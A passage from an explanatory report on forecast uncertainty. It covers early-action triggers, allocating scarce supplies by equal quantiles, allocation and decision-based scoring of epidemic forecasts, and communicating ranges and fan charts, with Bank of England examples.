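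Djibouti also shows how slow funding can undo the benefit of a fast trigger. The forecast met the trigger on 14 November 2023, and the national society began work two days later with its own money. The federation's funds arrived a week after the official notification, when the early actions were almost over.

Pakistan's protocol missed severe floods in September 2025 because cloudbursts caused them in the north-west, outside the areas it covered, and the river never reached its trigger. Changing the probability setting would not have helped. On two other rivers, forecasts met the triggers of a new, larger plan at the end of August, but the IFRC had not yet formally approved it, so German donors paid for the early action instead. GPPi, a Berlin research institute, evaluated Germany's spending and found a similar problem on a larger scale, with weak links between money for designing triggers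 and money for acting on them.

### Choosing a horizon for displacement

The six-month range in the example doesn't show when the total might pass 50,000. If tents take six weeks to arrive, an agency needs to know whether that is likely to happen in the second month or the sixth, which requires simulated paths or a shorter forecast. Hoffmann Pham and Luengo-Oroz recommend choosing the horizon to suit the decision. If supplies take six weeks to order, a two-month forecast is sensible.

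After consulting its staff in Somalia, the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, chose to forecast monthly arrivals in each of the country's 18 regions, one to three months ahead. It considered one to three months the right amount of time to prepare a response, and it forecast by month because much of the data came only once a month.

Hoffmann Pham and Luengo-Oroz trained models on data up to December 2018 and tested them on the next 20 months. One month ahead, the best model had a typical error (root mean square) of 6,288 people, compared with 6,437 when the average of all past months was used as the forecast. Three months ahead, the past average beat every model. These errors are large compared with average arrivals of 3,255, and the models generally underestimated sudden surges.

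The past average does well on typical error but is nearly useless as a trigger, because it hardly changes from month to month and so cannot signal a surge. Hoffmann Pham and Luengo-Oroz suggest training models to predict large increases directly, for example by defining "large" as enough arrivals to require a new shelter. They also discuss the unequal harm from overestimating and underestimating arrivals. Overestimates can divert supplies from a real emergency, but one practitioner they cite would rather destroy expired medicines than run short, which implies a very low cost-loss ratio.

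*Modeling Population Movements under Uncertainty at the Border in Humanitarian Crises* (De Nieves Gutiérrez de Rubalcava, Sánchez Piñeiro and colleagues, 2022) describes a UNHCR tool that forecasts average daily arrivals 30 days ahead at the border between Brazil and Venezuela, with ranges built by resampling. Staff use plausible numbers from these ranges in a simulation of the shelter system. If 500 people arrive each day and the border post can register only 300, the queue grows by 200 a day. The simulation shows when conditions would trigger parts of UNHCR's contingency plan. It also helped make discussions about opening new shelters, which the Brazilian government decides, more technical. The ranges rest on only nine months of data after the border reopened, so there was little chance to test them on a surge.

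When no forecast is good enough, agencies have to base the trigger on events that have already begun. In March 2025, the IFRC approved its first protocol for population movement, which covers people fleeing armed conflict in Colombia. The Colombian Red Cross struggled to set a threshold, even after analysing several years of displacement records with German help. It decided to rely partly on official documents, such as the minutes of local committees that deal with victims of the conflict. The protocol aims to start helping within 72 hours, but armed groups sometimes delay or suppress those documents, so the trigger may fail in the places where people most need it.

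## Using ranges to divide limited resources

A trigger determines whether an agency should act. When several places need help at once and supplies are short, the agency also has to decide how much to send to each.

### The equal-quantile rule

Suppose a health ministry has 250 oxygen machines to send to two districts before the flu peak and cannot move them afterwards. It wants to leave as few patients as possible without one. For each district, its forecast of how many patients will need a machine at the peak is a bell curve with a mean of 100. The standard deviation is 10 in district A, which has a long record, and 40 in district B, which doesn't.

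Another machine helps a district only if the district would otherwise run short, so the machine's expected benefit is the probability of a shortage there. If the ministry sends 125 machines to each district, the chance of a shortage is 0.6% in A and 27% in B. Moving one machine from A to B raises A's expected unmet need by about 0.006 patients and lowers B's by about 0.27.

The ministry should keep moving machines until both districts have the same chance of a shortage, which happens when A has 110 and B has 140. Each district then has the 84% quantile of its own forecast, and so a 16% chance of a shortage. The expected number of patients without a machine falls from 6.5 to 4.2.

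The same argument works for any number of places. Sharing *K* units leaves the least expected unmet need when every place gets the same quantile of its own forecast, at the level where the quantiles add up to *K*. Inventory researchers often credit this rule to a 1963 textbook by George Hadley and Thomson Whitin. The size of the supply determines the quantile level here, whereas the calendar shop's costs determined the level it ordered.

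There is usually no formula for the level, so a computer finds it by trial. It adds up every place's 50% quantile, tries a lower level if the sum exceeds the supply or a higher one if it falls short, and repeats until the two match. For the two districts, the results are:

| Machines available | Shared quantile | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 16% | 90 | 60 |
| 200 | 50% | 100 | 100 |
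| 250 | 84% | 110 | 140 |
| 282 | 95% | 116 | 166 |

The uncertain district, B, gets more machines than the predictable one, A, when machines are plentiful and fewer when they are scarce. If the ministry had only 150 machines and gave each district 75, A would almost certainly need all of its machines, but there is a 27% chance that B would need fewer than 75. Moving some of B's machines to A would therefore reduce the expected shortage.

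The table also shows why one fixed range per place is usually not enough. The upper ends of the districts' 90% ranges, 116 and 166, are the right allocation only if the ministry has 282 machines. For any other supply, it needs a different quantile. If all the forecasts have the same shape, the ministry can find that quantile by going the same fraction of the way up each range, but this doesn't work if the shapes differ.

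Suppose three districts all have the 90% range from the trigger example, 20,000 to 60,000 displaced people, but one forecast is a bell curve, one has a long upper tail and one has a long lower tail. An agency that had supplies for 120,000 people and knew only the ranges would send each district enough for 40,000. The medians are 40,000, 34,600 and 45,400 respectively, which add up to 120,000, so the best division gives each district enough for its median. Equal shares would leave about 900 more people without supplies on average than this division would.

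Ranges without a stated level are even less suitable for dividing resources. FEWS NET's band for El Salvador is much wider relative to need than its band for Sudan, so dividing food according to the upper ends of the bands would favour El Salvador only because of how FEWS NET rounds.

Unlike a range for a total over several weeks, the rule doesn't require an estimate of correlation, because expected shortages add up the same way whether or not the districts have bad weeks together. But each forecast has to be for the quantity that the supply will serve, which is the peak for reusable machines and the total for drugs.

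The rule also assumes every unmet need is equally harmful. If the ministry thinks a shortage in B is twice as harmful as one in A, because the nearest other hospital is far away, it should keep moving machines to B until B's chance of a shortage is half of A's.

### The allocation score

Gerding, Reich and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules*, use this rule to score forecasts. They work out how a forecast would have divided the supply, wait for the actual needs, and count the shortage that a better division could have avoided:

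allocation score = total unmet need − unavoidable unmet need

The unavoidable part is the total need minus *K*, or zero if there was enough for everyone. The best possible score is 0.

In one example, two places have exponential forecasts, in which small needs are the most likely and larger ones become steadily less so. An exponential distribution has a single parameter, its scale, which is also its mean, and here the scales are 1 and 4. Every quantile is proportional to the scale, so the best division is always one part to four. With *K* = 10, the places get 2 and 8 units.

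The actual needs are 1 and 10. The first place wastes 1 unit, and the second is 2 units short. Total need is 11, so a shortage of 1 is unavoidable, and the allocation score is 2 − 1 = 1.

With *K* = 5, the places get 1 and 4 units. The second place is 6 short, but a shortage of 6 was unavoidable, so the score is 0. Sending all 5 units to the second place would also have scored 0, because the score depends only on the total shortage. Scores are usually highest when the supply is close to the total need, because almost any division uses up a much smaller supply, and a much larger one gives every place enough.

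### How a wrong forecast can give the right division

Gerding and colleagues then double both scales, to 2 and 8. The forecast now predicts twice as much need in each place, but the best division of 10 units is still 2 and 8, so the allocation score is still 1.

Suppose the true distributions have scales 1 and 4. To show how calibration matters, the table compares the correct forecast with one twice as high and one half as high. The last two columns are for a different decision, in which the agency also chooses how much to buy. Each unit costs $1 and each unit of unmet need costs $10, so the agency should buy the 90% quantile for each place.

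| Forecast scales | 90% ranges | Coverage | Division of 10 units | Units bought | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4 (correct) | 0.05 to 3; 0.2 to 12 | 90% | 2 and 8 | 11.5 | $16.50 |
| 2 and 8 | 0.1 to 6; 0.4 to 24 | 90% | 2 and 8 | 23.0 | $23.50 |
| 0.5 and 2 | 0.03 to 1.5; 0.1 to 6 | 75% | 2 and 8 | 5.8 | $21.60 |

All three forecasts are equally useful for dividing a fixed supply, because an error that multiplies every place's need by the same factor doesn't change any place's share. But when the agency sets the budget, the high forecast leads it to buy twice as much as it should, and the low forecast half as much.

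The doubled forecast happens to have 90% coverage because the distribution is exponential. About 9.75% of outcomes fall below its ranges and only 0.25% above them, instead of 5% on each side. Counting the misses on each side would reveal this error, but checking coverage alone would not.

Which errors cancel depends on the shape of the forecasts. In the oxygen machine example, an overconfident forecaster might halve both standard deviations. The 90% ranges would then contain the actual need only 59% of the time, but the ministry would still send 110 machines to A and 140 to B. If the forecaster instead doubled both the means and the standard deviations, the ministry would think machines were very scarce and send 170 to A and 80 to B. The expected number of patients without a machine would rise from about 4 to 28.

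The meteorologist Allan Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguishes a forecast's quality, which is how well it matches what happens, from its value, which is the benefit decision-makers get from using it. *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) quotes his statement that "Forecasts possess no intrinsic value." The doubled forecast has lower quality than the correct one, the same value for an agency sharing 10 units, and less value for an agency buying them. Murphy also warned that value may not rise steadily with quality, because quality has many aspects and a single score can miss the one that matters.

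### A test on COVID-19 hospital admissions

Gerding and colleagues tested the allocation score on forecasts that modelling teams had submitted to the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub. The forecasts were for new hospital admissions on a single day, 14 days ahead, in all 50 states and Washington, DC. They covered 15 Mondays from 22 November 2021 to 28 February 2022, before and during the Omicron wave.

The hypothetical supply was 15,000 units a day of a medical resource, with one unit needed per admission. This supply was too small at the peak of the wave and more than enough before and after it. Gerding and colleagues compared the models with two simple methods that don't model the epidemic. One assumes that each state's latest figure will continue, with some uncertainty around it, and the other divides the supply among states by population.

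The table gives results for 3 January 2022, near the national peak, and averages over the 13 weeks from 29 November to 21 February. The weighted interval score is averaged over states. Lower is better for both scores.

| Forecast | Allocation score, 3 January | Weighted interval score, 3 January | Allocation score, 13 weeks | Weighted interval score, 13 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CU-select | 669 | 133 | 502 | 81 |
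| Division by population | 865 | – | 464 | – |
| Hub's combined forecast | 873 | 159 | 389 | 70 |
| USC-SI_kJalpha | 995 | 91 | 1,473 | 155 |
| Latest figure continues | 1,175 | 170 | 594 | 93 |
| JHUAPL-Bucky | 1,358 | 102 | 643 | 112 |
| JHUAPL-SLPHospEns | 1,540 | 129 | 526 | 67 |

On 3 January, JHUAPL-Bucky had the second-best weighted interval score of the ten models but the third-worst allocation score. Its ranges were wide and often contained the actual admissions, but the division based on them sent too much to states such as Pennsylvania and Michigan and too little to Florida and California. CU-select's forecasts were too low, which hurt its weighted interval score, but this error cancelled out in the division because the model was better at predicting how need would compare between states.

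The two scores agreed much better over the whole period than on 3 January alone. The rank correlation between them was only about 0.33 for the ten models on 3 January (1 would mean identical rankings), but about 0.83 for the nine models with forecasts in all 13 weeks. Among those nine, the same four models ranked highest on both scores, though in a different order. An agency choosing one model for the whole winter would therefore have lost little by relying on the general score.

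The 13-week average allocation scores also depend heavily on a few weeks. On the first three Mondays of December and the last three of February, the average score across models was below 100 because there were enough resources for nearly everyone. Scores were highest at the end of December and the end of January, when national admissions were close to 15,000.

Over the 13 weeks, only the hub's combined forecast did better than dividing by population, by 75 patients a day, or 0.5% of the supply. Gerding and colleagues point out that a difference in scores may be small compared with the errors in carrying out a planned allocation. On these results, a health department without a good combined forecast could reasonably have divided the supply by population.

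The rankings did not depend heavily on the choice of 15,000. Gerding and colleagues recalculated the 3 January scores for every supply from 200 to 60,000 units, in steps of 200, and the rankings were fairly stable. The scores peaked at a supply near 19,581, the actual number of admissions that day. When the supply is uncertain, they average the score over many values of *K*, with more weight on the likelier ones. With equal weights, CU-select still came first, but USC-SI_kJalpha fell from third among the models to seventh.

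They acknowledge three main limits of the score. It counts a shortage as equally harmful everywhere, so it ignores fairness and the greater vulnerability of some populations. It covers a single decision, whereas health officials redistribute supplies repeatedly as an epidemic moves. It also assumes that supplies don't affect later need, which fits ventilators but not preventive vaccines, because a state that receives more vaccines will later have fewer patients.

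The teams also did not know about this score when they submitted their forecasts. Each forecast consisted of 23 quantiles, so Gerding and colleagues had to fill in the rest of the distribution, using bell curves beyond the 1% and 99% quantiles. If a team expected a longer upper tail, the reconstructed forecast could produce a division the team would not have chosen. The score is then no longer proper, because a team could expect to do better by reporting quantiles it doesn't believe.

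### Decision-based scoring since 2024

Gerlee, Lundh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts in a cost-loss situation*, show why general scores can miss what matters to a planner. Suppose two bell-curve forecasts are equally wide, but one is centred too high and the other too low by the same amount. They prove that if the outcome also follows a bell curve, both forecasts have the same expected logarithmic score and weighted interval score, but their costs to a planner can be very different.

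The agency that can spend $1 million preparing for displacement to avoid an $8 million loss should expect to save money by preparing when the chance of a crisis is above 12.5%. If the true chance is 30% but the low forecast puts it below 12.5%, an agency following that forecast waits, at an expected cost of $2.4 million. If it follows the high forecast, it prepares and pays $1 million. If the true chance is only 5%, following the low forecast costs less, at an expected $0.4 million.

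Gerlee and colleagues also scored forecasts of the US flu season's peak, made at the start of each season, by how much money they would save someone deciding whether to prepare for a severe season. They measured this as relative economic value, using the share of past seasons that were severe as the baseline. The CU-BMA model had the highest average value, 0.47, but the second-worst logarithmic score of the models compared. The model with the best logarithmic score had an average value of −0.10.

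This is weak evidence that the two kinds of score generally disagree. Only seven seasons had usable forecasts, and only one, 2017/18, was severe. CU-BMA gave that season a 54.5% chance of being severe and the six others between 2% and 39%, so its lead depends largely on one good forecast. *Evaluating the Relationship Between Forecast Accuracy and Economic Value of Forecast* (Blomster, 2026), a master's thesis that Gerlee supervised, used forecasts one to four weeks ahead, which provide far more events. Its rankings of ten flu models by accuracy and by value were generally positively correlated, though not identical.

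Raeth and Ludwig (2025), in *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, compared forecasts for 2021 from an AI model, Arches, and a conventional model from Europe's main weather centre. The two models had similar CRPS for temperature 15 days ahead. Raeth and Ludwig then simulated farmers who used the forecasts to decide whether to protect their crops from frost. Compared with the conventional model, Arches led to costs up to 15% lower for hardy crops, which only severe cold damages, and up to 11% higher for sensitive ones.

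The differences were small when the simulated user was a wind-farm operator promising to deliver a certain amount of power. Raeth and Ludwig suggest this decision depends about equally on the whole range of wind speeds, much as a general score does. The frost decision depends only on temperatures near one threshold, to which a general score may give little weight. The case for a score designed for a particular decision is stronger when the decision depends more on one part of the distribution.

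Some researchers go further and train forecasting models to minimize the loss from a decision. The part of the distribution that matters for the decision can change with each forecast, according to *Decision-Aware Training for Sample-Based Generative Models* (2026). For example, a wind-farm operator needs precision at low wind speeds on calm days and at high speeds on windy ones, so training with a fixed emphasis on one part of the distribution wouldn't work.

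### The case for general scores

Most public forecasts have many users, and no single decision represents them all. An oxygen supplier, a hospital manager and a school principal may all read the same flu forecast. The weighted interval score is a reasonable compromise for such a mixed group. Scoring one quantile is equivalent to scoring the orders of a buyer with one particular cost-loss ratio, so averaging over many quantiles is like averaging over many buyers.

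Such an average still rests on an assumption about the users, because it weights all ratios from 0 to 1 equally. If most users lose far more from a shortage than from a surplus, as hospitals often do, the upper quantiles matter more than the score implies. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) explains that the choice of proper score determines which of two imperfect forecasts scores better, so the choice needs care.

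Losses are also hard to quantify. Raeth and Ludwig could not find a published, explicit cost function for any weather-dependent decision, so they invented their own. Gerlee and colleagues think it is impossible to find an exact cost-loss ratio for a severe flu season, although a health department could estimate a range by pricing vaccination campaigns, hospital stays, sick leave and lost health. Gerding and colleagues concede that it may be essentially impossible to quantify the loss for officials who use a forecast to keep the public informed about an outbreak.

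The most serious objection is that tuning a forecast to one decision can make it worse for others. In the exponential example, a forecaster judged only on the allocation score would have no reason to correct a forecast that was twice as high as it should be, and an agency that used it to set a budget would overspend. In practice, according to *DFF* (2025), training a model on one decision with limited data can similarly scale its predictions by a constant factor, so they lose their physical meaning.

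Correcting a finished forecast carries the same risk. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) notes that an adjustment suited to one measure of loss might not suit another, and studies when a single adjustment can work for all of them. *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (2025) aims for one prediction that leads to good decisions for any user, with public weather and epidemic forecasts in mind. The method predicts the probability of a yes-or-no event, so it doesn't directly solve the problem of dividing supplies, which requires a whole distribution for each place.

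Gerding and colleagues recommend using decision-based scores alongside general ones. The CDC still relies on general scores for flu. In *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting*, Hines, Mathis and colleagues (2026) evaluated the hospital-admission forecasts with a log-transformed, relative version of the weighted interval score. This score suits comparisons of forecasting skill, but it doesn't measure how many patients would go untreated under a given division of supplies.

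A forecasting hub that wants to use the allocation score has to announce it in advance. Even then, as Gerding and colleagues point out, a team that knows it will be judged on how it divides 15,000 units could enter its preferred allocations as its medians. The team's score would be fair, but anyone who used those medians as ordinary forecasts would be misled. Gerding and colleagues suggest that hubs instead ask teams to submit their allocations separately, for one or more sizes of supply. The quantiles could then still show what each team expects, though teams would have to submit more numbers and would need software to calculate them.

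## Reporting the range to decision-makers

A ministry that has built and scored its forecast may have thousands of simulated paths, but most officials will read only two or three numbers. The summary's writer has to choose the range's stated probability level, decide whether to mark a central value, round the endpoints, explain what the range assumes and say when a new one will replace it.

### What each extra point of certainty costs

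For a bell-curve forecast, each stated level corresponds to a fixed number of standard deviations on either side of the mean. The table applies this to the four-week hospital total, which has a mean of 460 and a standard deviation of 56.

| Stated level | Half-width in standard deviations | Range for the total | Width | Totals outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.67 | 422 to 498 | 76 | 1 in 2 |
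| 80% | 1.28 | 388 to 532 | 144 | 1 in 5 |
| 90% | 1.64 | 368 to 552 | 184 | 1 in 10 |
| 99% | 2.58 | 316 to 604 | 288 | 1 in 100 |

Raising the certainty of a range from 50% to 80% widens it by about 2.3 patients per percentage point. Going from 80% to 90% adds 4 per point, and going from 90% to 99% adds nearly 12. The last step widens the range even more when extreme errors are common. Under a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard model for such errors, the 99% range is 2.5 times as wide as the 90% range, compared with 1.6 times for a bell curve.

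Very high coverage levels are also hard to check. A forecaster whose "99%" ranges really hold 95% of the time has about a one in three chance of no misses in 22 hurricane seasons. For most public forecasts, 80% or 90% is a better choice, and an agency can also show a 50% range inside it.

Readers often prefer ranges that are too narrow. Ilan Yaniv and Dean Foster (1995) asked people to compare answers to factual questions, such as how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987. Given the answers "140 to 150" and "50 to 300", most people preferred the narrow one, although only the wide one contains the true figure, 159. Yaniv and Foster concluded that people trade accuracy against informativeness.

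The preference for the narrow answer is more reasonable than it looks. If both answers were 90% ranges, the narrow one, which is 10 wide and misses by 9, would have an interval score of 10 + 20 × 9 = 190. The wide one would score 250, and lower is better. The wide answer scores better only at stated levels above 92.5%. But someone who treated the top of the narrow range as a limit and ordered 150 chairs for the delegations would be nine short.

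Wide ranges can make a forecaster seem ignorant. Løhre, Juanchich and colleagues (2019) ran six experiments on climate forecasts and found that people more often associated wide ranges with uncertainty than with certainty, although a wider range is more likely to contain the outcome. The answers depended partly on how the question was worded. A ministry that reports a 99% range instead of a 90% one to be safe may therefore leave readers less confident in the forecast. If the ministry prints the percentage beside the range, readers can at least see why it is wide.

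### Central values and rounding

Readers given a range without a central value may use the midpoint. That is harmless for a bell curve but can mislead when the forecast is lopsided. One of the displacement forecasts in the trigger example had a 90% range of 20,000 to 60,000 and a long upper tail. Its midpoint is 40,000, but its most likely value is about 31,000, its median 34,600 and its mean 36,600. An agency that marks a central value should say which kind it is. The median is usually the safest choice, because the outcome is equally likely to fall on either side of it.

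When a chart marks a centre, people may treat it as the whole forecast. In *Anchors aweigh?*, McMahon, Naylor and colleagues showed charts of invented inflation forecasts to 300 members of the British public and 75 experts. When the chart had only a central line, half of the public group correctly answered that they couldn't tell how much uncertainty there was, and the other half thought there was little. Many people also saw little uncertainty in a dot plot, which shows each forecaster's best guess and, like the Federal Reserve's participant ranges, measures only disagreement among forecasters.

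The Bank of England's partial solution is its fan charts, which shade bands of probability around a central path. The darkest band should contain the outcome on only 30 occasions out of 100, so the outcome should land outside it more than twice as often as inside.

The amount of rounding should depend on the width of the range. Rounding the ministry's 90% range to the nearest ten hardly changed its coverage. Rounding to the nearest hundred gives 400 to 600, which contains the total only 85% of the time, and nearly all the misses are below the range. Rounding outwards to 300 to 600 raises the coverage to 99%, so the "90%" label would be much too low. A sensible rule is to use a rounding unit of at most about a tenth of the width and then recalculate the coverage level.

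### What the range assumes

Between July and November 2026, the Bank of England's central projection for inflation at the end of 2027 rose from 2.1% to 4.0%, mainly because energy prices had risen, according to its November *Monetary Policy Report* (2026). The Bank's central projections assume that energy prices will follow futures prices, and gas futures prices for the forecast period had risen by about 65% since July.

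The same kind of assumption explains much of the Bank's worst recent forecast error. In *Central reservations* (2026), Alan Taylor, a member of the committee that sets UK interest rates, attributes much of the peak error in 2022 to energy prices that departed from the assumed path after Russia invaded Ukraine, and to other global factors. He considers it unfair to blame the forecasters for this.

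That defence is fair to the forecasters, but it doesn't help someone who used the forecast to set a budget. Suppose a 90% range holds 90% of the time when its assumptions come true and 30% of the time when they don't. If the assumptions fail one time in four, the range holds only 75% of the time. The forecaster could honestly call it a 90% range given the assumptions, but an official who overlooked that condition would be overconfident.

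An agency can widen the range to allow for assumptions that turn out to be wrong. The Bank bases the width of its fan charts on its past forecast errors, including those caused by surprises in energy prices, so the width allows for surprises similar in size to past ones. The centre of the fan still depends on the assumed path.

A forecast for policymakers also has to make clear whether it includes the effects of their own response. *Evolving approaches to monetary policy communication in the face of uncertainty* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, gives an example. In its model, a surge in demand would raise inflation by 2 percentage points, but higher interest rates halve the rise. Readers who see only the smaller figure may wonder why interest rates need to go up at all. Similarly, a forecast of hunger that already assumes a large aid programme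 could persuade a donor that the programme is unnecessary. Publishing forecasts both with and without the response avoids this.

### When to update

Agencies should fix publishing dates in advance, as NOAA does for its May and August outlooks, so that nobody suspects them of choosing a convenient moment. But a fixed timetable can leave an obviously wrong range in place. The ministry could promise an extra update if the total so far makes the published range implausible, for example if 400 patients arrive in the first two weeks of a four-week forecast of 368 to 552.

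Repeated revisions in the same direction are a warning sign, because a forecaster who can predict the next revision should already have made it. Four in a row would happen by chance only one time in eight. Taylor reports that from February 2025 to February 2026 the Bank repeatedly lowered its inflation forecasts and raised its estimates of spare capacity in the economy. Taylor attributes this partly to the Bank building each forecast by adding news to the previous one, which carried old distortions forward.

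An agency should also keep the ranges it replaces. If it scores only the last update before the outcome, its forecasts will look more accurate than the ones people had when they made their decisions.

### Do people decide better with a range?

Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) asked people to play the manager of a road maintenance company, who could pay to salt the roads or risk a penalty if the roads froze. People who were told how uncertain the overnight temperature forecast was made better decisions, both about when to salt and when not to, than people who were told only the temperature. They also trusted the forecast more.

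In an experiment by Goodwin, Önkal and Thomson (2010), ranges did not reliably lead to better production decisions than point forecasts. Using a range to plan production is harder than using a probability of freezing. A reader can put the probability straight into the cost-loss rule, but has to turn a range for demand into the right quantile, as the calendar shop did. An agency that knows what its readers are deciding can work out that quantile for them.

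Evidence is mixed on how stating uncertainty affects trust, though the effects are mostly small. In five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) found that stating the uncertainty around a figure reduced trust only a little, and mostly when they expressed it in words instead of numbers. Their figures described the present, such as the number of migrants, so the results may not fully apply to forecasts.

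The drawbacks and benefits of reporting a forecast as a range may come at different times. In the second part of their study, McMahon and colleagues showed 1,600 people in the UK a central bank's inflation forecast, either as a single line or as a fan chart. Participants gave their own expectations, saw the forecast miss, and then saw a new forecast. They earned money for accurate answers.

At first, a single-line forecast pulled people's expectations towards it slightly more than a fan chart did. After the forecast missed, expectations drifted away from it, especially when the error was large and moved inflation away from its target. The drift was smaller among people who had seen a fan chart. A new forecast brought expectations only part of the way back. McMahon and colleagues compare the fan chart to an insurance policy for the central bank's reputation. A forecaster who publishes for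 many years will sometimes miss, so the fan chart's slightly weaker initial pull on expectations seems worth accepting.

The public also consistently underestimated how uncertain inflation was. Fan charts made their estimates more realistic, and charts covering 90% of the distribution helped more than those covering 70%. So although people may prefer narrow ranges, as Yaniv and Foster found, they learn more about uncertainty from wide ones.

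### Choosing a chart

In the first part of their study, McMahon and colleagues compared six formats. On a scale from 1 (very difficult) to 7 (very easy), the single line scored 4.9 with the public and 6.2 with experts, the fan chart 4.1 and 5.8, and a "speedometer" dial 3.3 and 3.4. About 80% of the public and over 95% of the experts could pick out the most likely value in any format, so the choice of format depends mainly on how well it conveys uncertainty. McMahon and colleagues judge the fan chart best overall.

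The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of chart design, because the charts also showed different probability levels. The fan chart showed 70% and 90% bands, the plain range showed 99%, and the box plot showed 50% and 99%. For a bell curve, a 99% range is 57% wider than a 90% range, so a difference in how much uncertainty people saw could come from the level instead of the design.

When many teams forecast the same thing, an agency could instead draw each forecast as its own line. *Striking a Balance* (2024) tested this in two experiments, with 695 and 389 participants, using real forecasts of US COVID-19 deaths four weeks ahead. Participants were told only that the deaths were from "a type of disease". Each person saw one design, clicked on the chart to predict the number of deaths and mark a range of possible outcomes, and then rated how surprising the real outcome was.

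The best design sorted the 24 to 44 forecasts into eight groups by their final value and drew one line from each group. In the first experiment, people's predictions were about 16% closer to the truth with these eight lines than with every line drawn, and in the second they were 11% closer. Their surprise at the outcome was also about 9 points lower on a 100-point scale in both experiments. In the first experiment, people who saw a single shaded range marked ranges about as wide as those who saw every line, but their odds of including the real outcome were only about half as high.

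Drawing one line per group can overrepresent outliers. If 37 teams agree and seven outliers each form their own group, seven of the chart's eight lines are outliers. This helps when the majority is wrong, and in three of the study's five sets of forecasts, the forecasts contrasted with the outcome. When the majority is right, it could make unlikely outcomes look typical. The chart also has no stated coverage level.

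The second experiment tested another design, which joined groups of forecasts at every time step into branching paths. This design more than doubled the odds that people's ranges included the outcome, mostly because people marked wider ranges. But they rated it less trustworthy and less accurate than the chart with every line. On the United Nations question, too, people preferred a different display from the one that led to wide, correct answers.

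### The Bank of England's fan charts

The Bank of England has published the uncertainty around its inflation forecasts since the 1990s. The BIS dates the first fan chart to 1993, while David Aikman, an economist at King's Business School, dates the current form to February 1996. In 2025, almost 75% of the 25 central banks that the BIS surveyed published fan charts.

After the Bank of England failed to foresee the inflation of 2021–22, it asked Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, to review its methods. One of the twelve recommendations in Bernanke (2024), *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, was to eliminate the fan charts, which he thought had "weak conceptual foundations", added little useful information and received little attention from the public. He wanted the Bank to describe risks more in words and to publish alternative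 scenarios alongside its central forecast. A scenario describes how a development, such as a long rise in energy prices, would affect inflation and growth.

The Bank of England (2024) committed on the day the review appeared to act on all twelve recommendations, and agreed that fan charts had not communicated risks to the public effectively.

Many outside economists were less convinced. *The Bernanke Review*, by Aikman and Barwell, collected responses from former Bank officials, academics and City economists. Kate Barker thought the fan charts in their existing form had probably outlived their time, but doubted that scenarios could show uncertainty about how a known shock feeds through the economy. Charles Goodhart objected that there are so many possible scenarios that choosing among them is even more arbitrary than drawing a fan chart. Michael Grady called the loss of a quantified balance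 of risks "a retrograde step".

Aikman's own objection is that a central bank that published only scenarios would be less accountable, because nobody could ever show that it was overconfident. With a 90% fan, anyone can check over the years whether inflation falls inside it nine times in ten. A scenario can't be checked this way because it has no stated probability.

The experiments don't settle the dispute. McMahon and colleagues found that people understand a fan chart when a researcher shows them one, which is compatible with Bernanke's point that few people look at fan charts. Sushil Wadhwani, another contributor to the collection, observed that only a tiny fraction of the population reads the Bank's publications. McMahon and colleagues also did not test scenarios, so we can't tell from their results whether scenarios would do better.

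### What the Bank publishes now

By late 2026 the Bank had adopted scenarios but kept its fan charts. Dhami, Goldby and colleagues (2025), in *Monetary policymaking at the Bank of England in uncertain times*, announced that the charts would stay "for now" but would reflect only past forecast errors, and that the committee would describe the balance of risks in words. Previously, the committee could also skew the fan to one side to show where it thought the risks lay.

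In April 2026, with a war in the Middle East disrupting energy supplies, the Bank published three scenarios and no central forecast. It had last omitted a central forecast in May 2020, at the start of the pandemic. Taylor thinks a central forecast remains indispensable because a scenario is always a departure from some baseline. Taylor also repeats Goodhart's warning that readers tend to assume the middle scenario is the forecast when the number of scenarios is odd.

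By November the Bank was again publishing a central projection, with two scenarios alongside it. The table gives the Bank's figures for inflation in the last quarter of each year.

| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse inflation scenario | 4.0% | 5.5% | 3.0% | 2.2% |
| Central projection | 3.8% | 4.0% | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| Weaker demand scenario | 3.8% | 3.6% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

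For the end of 2027, the adverse scenario is 1.5 points above the central projection and the weaker demand scenario is only 0.4 points below it, which suggests that the main risk is higher inflation. The fan chart isn't designed to show that tilt, so it can leave a reader with a different impression. The Bank gives neither scenario a probability, so a company deciding whether to insure against 5% inflation can't apply the cost-loss rule to them.

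The fan's 90% also assumes no shock on the scale of the pandemic, because the Bank of England calculates the width from errors since 2004 but leaves out the pandemic as exceptional. If one quarter in fifteen brought such a shock, and the outcome fell outside the fan each time, the fan would contain the outcome 84% of the time. Including the pandemic has a drawback too, since a BIS model shows that a few extreme quarters can greatly widen the fan for economic growth. The Bank's choice is reasonable because it discloses the exclusion, but the disclosure is in a footnote.

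### Putting probabilities on scenarios

Adrian, Luciani and colleagues (2026) argue in *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy* that a central bank should connect scenarios, which explain why something might happen but not how likely it is, with fan charts, which show only the likelihood. Their method, called Scenario Synthesis, treats each scenario as a probability distribution and takes a separate reference distribution for the whole range of outcomes from a survey or a statistical model. It then finds the weights that make the mixture of scenarios match the reference as closely as possible.

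A simplified example uses the Bank's three inflation projections for the end of 2028. Suppose each is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, centred on 1.2% (weaker demand), 2.0% (central) and 3.0% (adverse inflation). Suppose also that a survey of forecasters gives a 20% chance of inflation above 3% and a 14% chance of inflation below 1%. Weights of about 21%, 50% and 29% on the three projections reproduce both survey probabilities.

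The weights depend heavily on the reference. If the survey gave only a 10% chance of inflation above 3%, the weight on the adverse scenario would fall from 29% to about 1%. If it gave a 60% chance, no weights would match it, because even the adverse scenario alone gives only 50%. The Bank would then know its scenarios were too mild.

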